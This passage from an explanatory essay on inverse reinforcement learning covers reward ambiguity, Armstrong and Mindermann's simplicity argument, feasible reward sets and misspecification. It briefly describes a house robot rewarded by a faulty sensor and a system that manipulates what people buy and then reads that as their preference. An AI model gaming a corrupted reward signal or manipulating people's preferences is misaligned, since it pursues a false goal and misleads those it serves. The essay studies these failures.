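*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what else remains open when the observer knows the planner, in this case a version of the Boltzmann rule. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Then the reward function

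R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour as R. Here s′ is the next situation, E is the average over the places the action may lead, and γ is the weight the person gives to the future. With γ = 1, the change is like paying a walker five points whenever she reaches a ridge and taking them back when she leaves it. Any two routes between the same two places gain or lose the same amount, so she has no reason to change her route. However much data the observer has from one environment, the reward function remains open to additions of this kind.

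Observing behaviour in other environments can help, because the observer works out the extra points for one map, and they would no longer cancel if the same paths led somewhere else. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, an inferred reward is guaranteed to carry over to new ones, even if the observer can't determine it completely.

When the planner is unknown, no number of environments is enough to tell R from −R, because a person who always seeks out what −R scores lowest behaves exactly like a person who always seeks out what R scores highest. Mistaking R for −R is also worse than mistaking R for R′. The best routes under R and R′ are the same in the environment where the observer watched the walker, whereas the best routes under R are the worst under −R in every environment.

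### The cost of a wrong guess

A system that doesn't know a person's values might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever they are. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that this can't work well either. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a system whose reward signal may be false, for instance because of a faulty sensor. They measured its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best possible policy would:

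Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

where V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) is the highest total any policy can reach. Their theorem is that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could suffer.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, rewards run from −1 to 1, so the proof can pair each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals possible under R, and let V be the total for the system's policy. Under R, the system's regret is M − V. Under −R, its total is −V and the best possible total is −m, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. The proof then takes the R for which M − m is largest.

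For example, suppose a system makes 100 decisions, each worth 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The worst possible regret is 200, for getting everything wrong. A policy that gets 80 decisions right under R scores 60, so its regret is 40. If −R is correct instead, the same policy scores −60, so its regret is 160. Tossing a coin for every decision gives an expected regret of 100 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

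Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a house robot that gets the maximum reward signal whenever it stands in the shower. The signal may come from a short circuit, in which case the robot should do something else, such as bake cakes. But the robot can't tell whether the signal for cakes is the false one instead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar theorem about the share of attainable value that a policy loses. In the simplest case, the true reward is for being in one of two situations. A policy can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the value whichever one it is.

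These results describe the worst case, and they hold because −R is treated as no less serious a possibility than R. Everitt and colleagues say their result isn't surprising, since they allowed the signal to be false in every conceivable way. Someone confident that judges don't usually aim at the opposite of what they want can ignore the bound, but that confidence is a belief about the judges' planners.

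### Three explanations nobody would accept

The main new claim in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, doesn't narrow the candidates enough. They start with three explanations they call degenerate, each of which fits any policy.

The indifferent planner returns π regardless of the reward function, and it is paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Under this pairing, a judge wants nothing and acts by rote. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. It is paired with R_π, a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so the judge wants to make exactly the decisions she makes. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward and is paired with −R_π, so the judge dislikes every decision she makes.

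A system would behave very differently depending on which of these reward functions it acted on. With zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything. With R_π, it would repeat the judge's decisions, including her mistakes, which amounts to imitation learning. With −R_π, it would avoid whatever she would have done. None of the three explanations allows for a person who errs only sometimes, because the indifferent and greedy ones imply that the judge never makes a mistake and the anti-greedy one implies that she always does.

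Every explanation of a person's behaviour, even a sensible one, has a counterpart that fits equally well, in which she wants the exact opposite and her way of acting on what she wants is also reversed. Suppose a planner p and a reward function R explain her behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice and gives p(R), which is π.

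Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example of opposite values producing the same act. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. In this round, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

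Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell whether she wanted to win or lose. If she wanted to win, the procedure would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. If she wanted to lose, it would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But a brain has no labelled variables, so the reader would have to know which quantity in the procedure stood for the chance of winning.

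Even complete knowledge of an agent's decision procedure may not reveal what it values. In an informal post on the same argument, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a button marked X. It then switches to another button, and switches back the next time X is pressed. Perhaps the machine wants to press the first button and X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and X frees it from a constraint. Or X may change what it enjoys, so that it always does what it wants. All three readings fit this complete description of the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same doubt about manipulative advertising, where a system may change what people buy and then conclude that they like the product.

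### Why a preference for simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Suppose someone has found the simplest pair of planner and reward function compatible with a person's policy π. A short routine can recover π by applying the planner to the reward function, and another short routine can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. To compute R_π, for instance, the second routine only has to run π and output 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't.

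The shortest program for a degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest program for the simplest pair by at most the length of these routines. If the simplest pair took a million bits and the routines a thousand, a degenerate pair would need at most 0.1 per cent more bits. Negating both the planner and the reward function adds even less length, since it takes two minus signs.

These lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes billions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages. They call a language c-reasonable if building a degenerate pair from a compatible one, or reversing a pair, never lengthens the shortest program by more than c, and reasonable if c seems low enough. Ordinary languages appear to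 qualify, since the greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the actions and a comparison with the best score so far. But "low enough" is a matter of intuition, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

A standard theorem shows that switching between two general-purpose languages changes complexities by at most a constant, which depends on the languages. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*, the complexities per symbol converge if the two languages are fixed and the sequences grow longer, but for one given sequence, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference arbitrarily large. A person's planner and reward function are one given object, so conclusions about their complexity can still depend on the language. Sterkenburg also points out that things are simple only relative to a way of describing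 them, just as they are probable only relative to a probability distribution. An analyst who picks a language in which the sensible explanation is short has therefore assumed the conclusion.

A more damaging objection is that an explanation can be nearly as short as another without being nearly as probable. Under the usual conversion of program length into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer of the paper complained that the constant could be large. The proof in the submitted version showed only that the degenerate pairs belonged to a set of simple pairs whose size grew exponentially with the constant. Occam's razor could therefore still select the sensible explanation if that explanation was even a modest number of bits shorter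 than the degenerate ones.

In the crisps example, a preference for short descriptions favours the wrong reading if the person really is tempted, because describing the temptation takes an extra number. It also doesn't distinguish β = 1 with a liking for crisps from β = −1 with a liking for salad, because the two descriptions are equally short and differ only in where the minus signs go.

### What remains a conjecture

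Armstrong and Mindermann did not establish whether the sensible explanation, meaning the one that matches human judgments about what is rational, is shorter or longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is well above the minimum length, but say they can't prove this because a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem.

One of their arguments is that biases take a lot of detail to describe. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most prone to it. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from errors and haven't found one.

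Neither point is decisive. A pair's length matters only relative to the length of the policy, and a human policy is enormously complicated. All the degenerate pairs are built from the policy π, and the shortest way to write π might be to run the person's real planner on her real reward function. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer programs that contain it. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The long search isn't evidence against it either, since physicists haven't finished their own search and many still expect the laws of nature to be simple.

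Their better argument is that the sensible explanation contains information that the policy lacks. It implies both what the person does and how far each action falls short of what she wants. A program that outputs both has to be longer than one that outputs only the actions, unless some short routine can work out the shortfalls from the actions.

Evidence that people disagree about such verdicts makes a short routine seem unlikely. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people break a standard rule of decision theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people report about their own values. The NIPS reviewer had objected that the submitted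 paper assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, but found the explanation in the reply convincing. The evidence makes the conjecture plausible, though a short routine that nobody has thought of would still refute it.

The reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be about as simple, and which was shorter could depend on the language's notation for a minus sign.

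This ambiguity matters more for a system that acts on someone's behalf than it does in physics. A physicist's theory also has a twin with two changes that cancel out, but the twin makes the same predictions, so for most purposes it doesn't matter which one the physicist uses. A system that acts for someone keeps the inferred reward function and replaces the planner with a better one. If that reward function has the extra minus sign, the new planner doesn't cancel it, and the system pursues the opposite of what the person wants. Armstrong makes a related point in *preferences as an instinctive stance*. He says the purpose of attributing preferences to people in this way is to satisfy those preferences, which is a different aim from predicting what people will do.

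### Other kinds of simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann tested two measures that count running time as well as program length. The indifferent planner avoids a penalty for running time because it runs the policy once and ignores the reward function. The greedy planner might be penalised for running the policy once for every available action to find the best one. However, if it receives the program for the reward function, it can avoid the penalty by checking whether that program is just a wrapper around a policy and, if so, running the policy directly.

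Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner is no better, because zero is the simplest possible reward function and the greedy planner is one of the simplest planners. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that used the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

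Armstrong and Mindermann infer that no form of simplicity is likely to be enough, which is more than their proofs show. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a note on Armstrong's post that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it is suggestive about regularization, the techniques machine learning uses to favour simple models, but says it doesn't clearly extend to them.

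In the discussion under the post, one reader argued that a few obvious constraints would solve the problem. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife makes a sandwich and doesn't hurt himself, so the reader would reject any reward function that favours the injury. Armstrong agreed that constraints like this eliminate many candidates, including the degenerate ones, but replied that a vast number of bad ones would remain. Another reader suggested requiring the planner to be good at achieving the reward, but noticed that this tends to pick out simple instrumental subgoals (things pursued as a means to something else), such as maximising entropy. Each of these constraints adds an assumption about what people want or how well they pursue it.

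### How people manage it

People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. If a colleague runs for a bus and misses it, nobody concludes that she wanted to miss it. Such inferences look like a counterexample to the argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal values.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem also applies to human observers. If people reach similar conclusions from behaviour that fits every possible set of values, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. They compare the ability to infer values to social skills, which feel simple to the people who have them but are very hard to program. People's agreement also has limits, as the cross-cultural studies show,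 and two people who share an assumption can both be wrong about the colleague.

People's statements about themselves don't avoid the problem. If the woman with the crisps says she wishes she ate more salad, her remark is more behaviour, and it fits a planner that makes her say things she doesn't mean. To treat it as evidence of her values, an observer has to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind, at least most of the time. This assumption is mild but normative, and a later section covers what it can support.

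Armstrong and Mindermann think that assuming people are rational apart from noise is too strong, and that assuming only that the explanation is simple is too weak. They see a lot of room between the two, and hope that a few modest assumptions would let an observer learn the rest from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts their result and uses behaviour from tasks where researchers know the reward or can label it, so that a system can learn how behaviour relates to reward. This method has to assume that the relation is the same in tasks where nobody knows the reward.

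## Proofs of what added assumptions can recover

Researchers have since proved several theorems of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for. Each theorem adds an assumption about people and shows what their behaviour then reveals about their values. A theorem's usefulness in practice depends on whether anyone could know that its assumption holds.

### People who are still learning what they like

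Someone new to a film service may try a few documentaries and a musical before she settles on thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use such a viewer to ask what an observer can infer while a person is still discovering her preferences. The viewer experiences the reward after each film, but the observer sees only which films she chose.

Their weaker assumption is that her average regret vanishes. Her regret after T evenings, measured against choosing the best option a* every time, is

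Regret(T) = T × R(a*) − Σ R(a_t), for t from 1 to T

For example, if her regret is 50 after 100 evenings and 500 after 10,000, her average regret has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 an evening. An observer can then find her best option by guessing each evening that it is whatever she chose the evening before. From the second evening on, each guess falls short by the same amount as the choice it copies. The first guess adds at most 1 to the total regret if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average regret of the guesses therefore approaches zero when hers does.

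The observer can't learn how strongly she prefers that option. Suppose she picks a thriller every evening. She has no regret whether she likes only thrillers or likes every kind of film equally. Any estimate of her reward function must be far from correct in at least one of these cases, and observing more evenings of thrillers doesn't help. The difference matters when no thrillers are available, because she would be disappointed in the first case but not in the second.

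The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps making mistakes of a known kind. In the second version of the assumption, her estimates of how much she likes each option converge on the truth, and she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a known β. She then never stops taking options she likes less, and how often she takes them shows how much less she likes them. The observer counts the share p(a) of evenings on which she chose each option and inverts the formula:

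R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options) + a constant

If she ends up choosing thrillers 70 per cent of the time and musicals 30 per cent, the gap is 0.85/β, as it was for crisps and salad. Her early choices distort these shares, but they matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error also vanishes. Their bound divides by the probability of the rarest option, so it is weak for options she rarely tries.

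An observer can see that someone's choices have settled, but can't tell whether they are best for her, since habit could produce the same record. Regret is defined by the true reward function, so nobody can measure it without knowing that function. The assumption that regret vanishes is most believable where feedback is quick and complete, as it is with films. A judge gets no such feedback on the defendants she jails, so there is much less reason to expect her regret to vanish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann version doesn't describe someone with limited abilities, since a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly.

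### People whose shortfall has a known limit

It is also possible to assume nothing about how people err and to limit only how much they lose by it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, attach a number ε to each demonstrator. It is a declared upper limit on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under the true reward function. They then keep every reward function r under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The result is called the feasible reward set:

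{ r : max r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k }

Here d_k lists how often demonstrator k takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less, and r·d_k is the reward she collects. The maximum is over every possible way of behaving. To make the limits comparable, Kim and colleagues scale the rewards so that none is negative and they sum to 1.

Take a judge who sees only one kind of case and releases 70 per cent of the defendants. Let r be the value of a release and 1 − r the value of jailing. If release is better, she loses the difference on the 30 per cent she jails, so her shortfall is 0.3 × (2r − 1). If jailing is better, her shortfall is 0.7 × (1 − 2r). The values of r that remain depend heavily on the limit:

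| Declared limit on her shortfall | Values of r that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only |
| 0.1 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 to 1 |

Suppose that release is worth 1 and jailing is worth 0, so her true shortfall is 0.3. A declared limit of 0.1 then excludes the truth, while a limit of 0.7 excludes nothing. A limit of 0 forces the analyst to conclude that she is indifferent, because a perfect judge would mix her decisions only if both options were equally good. Her behaviour is the same under every limit, so the declared limit is itself information about value. It determines how far the analyst can rule out the possibility that she usually chooses the worse option.

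Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible reward functions can only stay the same or shrink. It shrinks exactly when her shortfall under some reward function still in the set exceeds her limit. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. The set shrinks if her limit is below α/n, where n is the number of combinations of situation and action that earlier demonstrators have visited, and α is the share of her behaviour that falls outside them. This is because one possible reward function gives 1/n for each visited combination and zero for the rest. The earlier demonstrators are all perfect under it, so it is still in the set, but the new demonstrator falls short by α/n. If there are 10 visited combinations and 40 per cent of her behaviour falls outside them, any limit below 0.04 removes that reward function.

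Kim and colleagues measure how close the set is to the right answer by its gap, the largest shortfall that a truly optimal policy would have under any reward function left in it. They prove two bounds on the gap. One applies when some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves almost optimally. If the mixture's behaviour is d and the optimal behaviour is d*, the gap is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

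where the first term adds up the differences in how often they take each action and ε is the mixture's average limit. It isn't surprising that nearly perfect demonstrators reveal nearly the right reward function.

The other bound needs no demonstrator who is close to optimal, provided that for every seriously wrong reward function there is someone whose limit exposes it. Suppose the optimal policy falls short by more than δ under a wrong reward function. Suppose also that the policy's lead over some demonstrator is larger under the wrong reward function than under a correct one, and that her shortfall under the correct one is within δ of her declared limit ε. Under the wrong reward function, her own shortfall is then

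(the optimal policy's shortfall) + (its lead over her) > δ + (ε − δ) = ε

This violates her limit, so the wrong reward function is ruled out. If every seriously wrong reward function is ruled out this way, the gap is at most δ. But the limits have to be tight, so someone has to know to within δ how far the relevant demonstrators fall short, which is nearly as hard as scoring their decisions.

Two standard methods can fail where the feasible set succeeds. Maximum-entropy IRL, a relative of the Boltzmann approach, finds the reward function that makes the whole record most probable. It tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when that is a shared mistake. Ranking methods learn from knowing which demonstrators are better, so they don't apply to people who are equally good at different things. Kim and colleagues construct records in which the first bound is arbitrarily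 small, yet the policy that is optimal under either method's inferred reward function still falls short by a fixed amount.

They also ran a test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut. With a declared limit of 0.1 for everyone, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward function fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a test with a language model, each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool and got the other four wrong. After learning from all five, the model trained with the new method preferred the right answer to a nearly right one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

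A reward function that values everything equally always remains possible, as the value 0.5 does in every row of the judge's table. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward function under which the demonstrators outperform some baseline policy by the most, where the baseline is known, or assumed, to be much worse. This claim about the baseline is a second statement about value that doesn't come from the record.

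The researchers knew the true goal in both tests. When the limits are unknown, they suggest tuning them, starting with mild limits and tightening them while monitoring the system's performance on validation data. This works for arithmetic, but there is no such performance score for a judge's values. A generous limit is easier to defend than a precise one, but it rules out less.

### Observers who can interfere

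A person may also choose badly because she misperceives the results of her choices. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that an observer who only watches may never be able to detect this, and they work out when intervening would help.

Take someone with two headache remedies. One works 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. When a remedy works she notices it 90 per cent of the time, and when it doesn't she still believes that it did 30 per cent of the time. These rates never change, so the bias is fixed. The remedies seem to her to work this often:

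0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54

A second hypothetical person perceives everything correctly, but has remedies that actually work 78 and 54 per cent of the time. Both people start with the same beliefs and update them correctly on what they perceive. Both choose by Thompson sampling. Before each choice, they draw a random guess at each remedy's success rate from their current beliefs and take the remedy with the higher guess. They mostly take the remedy that seems better, but still try the other one while they are unsure.

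The two people's choices have exactly the same probabilities, however long an observer watches. The proof goes one choice at a time. Call the choices a person has made so far, together with the results she perceived, her history. At the start both histories are empty. Suppose that after some number of choices, every possible history is equally likely for both people. The probability that a history continues with remedy k and perceived result y is

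P(history) × P(chooses k, given the history) × P(perceives y, given k)

The first factor is equal for both by assumption. The second is equal because the same history leads to the same beliefs, and the same beliefs lead to the same chance of picking each remedy. The third is equal because both perceive each remedy as succeeding equally often, 78 or 54 per cent of the time. So every history that is one step longer is also equally likely for both, and the same argument applies to each further step. The observer sees only the choices, and their probabilities are also equal for both because they are sums of these equal probabilities over the perceived results he can't see.

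If the observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to be biased or unbiased, he will still think so after seeing any number of her choices. Biechy and colleagues checked this by training classifiers on simulated records of up to 800 choices, and the classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time.

The bias does limited harm in this example. The woman still comes to prefer the better remedy, though she sees a difference of 24 percentage points when it is really 40. A system working from her choices might therefore judge that the better remedy isn't worth a higher price when it is. A different bias, which Biechy and colleagues included in their simulations, can reverse her preference. It makes her count 30 per cent of successes and 80 per cent of failures as successes. The better remedy then seems to work 40 per cent of the time and the worse one 60, and her choices match those of someone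 for whom the worse remedy really is better.

The proof depends on the observer not knowing how well the remedies work, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew where every action led. Someone with clinical trial results could tell the two people apart, and in the simulations, an observer who saw the real outcomes could too. A record that includes outcomes is therefore more useful here than one of choices alone, as long as the recorded outcome is what the person cares about.

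An observer without outcomes can sometimes learn from interfering. Biechy and colleagues consider one who can force an option to fail several times in a row, for instance by swapping the tablets for dummies. This exposes confirmation bias, which differs from a fixed bias because it grows with the person's confidence. In their model, if she believes that an option succeeds with probability m, the chance that she registers a failure is at most

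C × (1 − m)^p, with p greater than 1

so a confident person hardly notices failures at all. After a run of forced failures, an unbiased person loses faith in the option and switches. A person with confirmation bias counts most of the failures as successes, becomes even more confident and carries on. The same tendency can also trap her without any interference. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices, because many had locked on to a worse option.

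In the main simulation of the test, the observer could separate the two types almost completely after 27 rounds when they chose freely, and after 16 when the observer could also dictate which option they took. But the simulated bias was extreme, with a biased user at first registering only about 3 in every 10,000 failures. The test also worked for considerably weaker biases, but the two types behave more alike as the bias weakens, and for some settings even 600 rounds were not enough.

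Forced failures can leave a fixed bias completely hidden. If the woman sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one, she and her unbiased counterpart both see a forced failure as a failure, so the proof still holds and their choices still match. If she takes 30 per cent of failures for successes, as in the example, their choices no longer match, because her counterpart recognises every forced failure. Biechy and colleagues don't work out how visible the difference would be, but it could be hard to see. After many forced failures, she would think the spoiled remedy works 30 per cent of the time and her counterpart would think it never works, but both would rate it below the 54 per cent remedy and switch. The observer would have to detect the bias from how quickly they gave up on the spoiled remedy or how often they went back to it.

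Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify a fixed bias of this kind. Their impossibility proof covers only fixed biases, so they also don't know whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. The positive result holds only if the person is one of the two types and chooses as the model assumes. For example, someone who keeps taking a failing remedy out of habit would look biased.

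The method also disrupts the work of the people it tests. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real use. Even the gentler version, which stops once a user switches, put unbiased users through nearly ten forced failures on average. In bail decisions, a forced failure would mean falsely telling a judge that a defendant had absconded. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricated outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and they suggest testing only people who have consented, when little is at stake, and with real counter-evidence.

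A less intrusive intervention is to choose the situations in which a person acts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that asks an expert to demonstrate a task in whichever available environment would reveal most about the reward function. In tests, this needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to reach an equally useful result, and it involved no deception. But its guarantees assume that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If she isn't, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to her shortfall. Choosing environments well therefore helps with the ambiguity that remains even when the demonstrator is good, but helps much less with a demonstrator's mistakes.

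### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

All of these theorems assume that some description of the person is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption will practically never hold. A complete account of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science, and the usual IRL models are far simpler than that. A model is misspecified if it differs from how the person really decides. The true reward function may then not fit the person's behaviour at all, and the analyst may be confident in a wrong answer. This problem is different from ambiguity, where several reward functions may fit but the model is correct, so the true one is among them.

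If misspecification only did damage in proportion to its size, a good model would be good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, set out to find whether it does. Let f be the analyst's model of how reward functions turn into behaviour, and g the way the person really behaves. The core of their definition is that f is robust to g, within an error ε, if

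f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies distance(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

Here R₂ is the person's true reward function and R₁ is the one the analyst infers from her behaviour.

The definition needs a distance between reward functions that reflects the preferences they represent. Plain numerical distance can be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but not the person's preferences, and if all the rewards are tiny, R and −R are numerically close but opposite in meaning. Skalse and Abate therefore first remove the differences that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies, then scale what remains to a standard length. The resulting distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they are exact opposites. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper in the same line of work, only classed two reward functions as equivalent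 or not, without measuring how large an error was. Hong and colleagues, whose results belong with the tests in the next section, used the plain numerical distance.

The Boltzmann model does well by this measure when it is exactly right, because every reward function it can infer ranks all policies in the correct order. But Skalse and Abate find that even a tiny mismatch between the model and actual human behavior can leave the inferred reward function far from the true one.

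A near tie shows how this can happen. Suppose someone's true preferences would lead her to pick option A 50.1 per cent of the time and B 49.9 per cent, but a slight habit that the model leaves out reverses the two figures. The analyst infers that she prefers B. The habit changed her behaviour by only 0.2 percentage points, but the distance between the true and inferred reward functions is 1, the largest possible. The same percentages could come from a careful chooser who is almost indifferent, in which case the mistake does her very little harm, or from a careless one, in which case it may do her a lot. For a careless chooser with β = 0.001, picking A 50.1 per cent of the time corresponds to a value gap of about 4, nearly five times the gap between crisps and salad at β = 1.

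One respect in which the usual models are known to be wrong is how people weigh the future. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. People's behaviour fits hyperbolic discounting better, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

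−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercise is one step closer and is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so she would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals like this.

Her behavior depends on how she handles the reversal. A resolute person joins the gym and exercises, as she originally planned. A naive one joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that she would go home, so she never joins. The same reward function can produce all three records, so an analyst who sees someone walk past the gym can't conclude that she doesn't care about being fit.

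Knowing how she discounts and which type she is doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the analyst knows that she is naive, discounts by 1/(1 + t) and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule. Her behaviour also fits a second reward function, in which buying has a reward of 1, exercising −2 and enjoying the benefits 2. Under this function too, joining is worth 1 more than going home, and exercising after she has joined is worth 1 less. The analyst therefore can't tell whether she wants to be fit but gives in to temptation, as under the first function, or likes being a member, as under the second.

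A system acting for her would need to work out what she would do if her preferences were consistent over time. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, the best plan under the first reward function is to join and exercise, for a total of 8.9. Under the second, it is to join and go home, which is worth 1, against 0.82 for exercising. A reminder to go to the gym would help her if the first reward function is hers and annoy her if the second is, and the system could not learn which is hers from any amount of data from this gym.

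Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In almost any environment where tasks end, and for any true reward function, there is another reward function that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. The only exception is when the person's discount over the first step equals γ. Choosing γ is also a normative assumption, because it settles whether the woman's view before joining or her view at the gym door counts as what she wants.

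Predictive accuracy is an unreliable way to detect a bad model, as Steinhardt and Evans explain in a post on learning values from behaviour. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her goal could reach 100 per cent, but it would score 98 if a slight error about how the work leads to the goal made it mispredict two days. An analyst who chose the better predictor would then choose the wrong account of what she wants. The mistake would only show up when a shortcut to the goal became available, because the first model predicts that she would ignore it and carry on with the work.

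Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the details of how she works to favour the right model, since people who enjoy a task do it differently from people who need it done, but they would not rely on this. They point out that researchers once expected language models built on the tree structure of grammar to predict text better than models that ignored it, and were wrong.

They also ran a small simulation of procrastination. A woman has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an IRL model that assumes optimal choice plus noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model attributes her earlier behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

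Wrong assumptions about what a person knows cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes she knew it was closed may infer that she wanted the walk. If she keeps forgetting her password, a model that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that she likes resetting it.

Steinhardt and Evans's last example is harder than these, where better data or a better model would at least help. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or is sure he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in many situations, including ones that have never come up. Most people, knowing what they do about addiction, would still say that an AI system assisting Bob shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt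 and Evans doubt that such knowledge can easily be written into a model as a formal assumption. They mention a proposal to rely on the choices people make after thinking hard, consulting experts or trying out the options. This replaces an assumption about how people err with the assumption that they err less when they take more care.

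## Tests in which the demonstrator's true goal is known

The proofs show what an observer could learn from people who fitted a model exactly. To test how well a method works in practice, researchers need cases where they already know the demonstrator's true goal. They usually simulate a demonstrator with a chosen reward function and a deliberate flaw, such as short-sightedness, and give the method only the resulting behaviour. They can also give real people a task with a known score, such as landing a spacecraft in a video game, and treat the score as what those people want.

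Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) say in *Human irrationality* that they simulated people instead of recruiting them because an experimenter can't choose a volunteer's biases and needs a theory of those biases to interpret what the volunteer says she wants. If that theory is wrong, the test will be wrong in the same way and nobody will notice.

### Alice's walk to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers preferences together with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In their main example, Alice can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two identical donut shops. She ignores the nearer donut shop, D1, and takes the shortest path to the café, but turns in at the other donut shop, D2, on the way. Her route is not the best one for either goal, because D1 was the nearer donut shop and she stopped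 before reaching the café.

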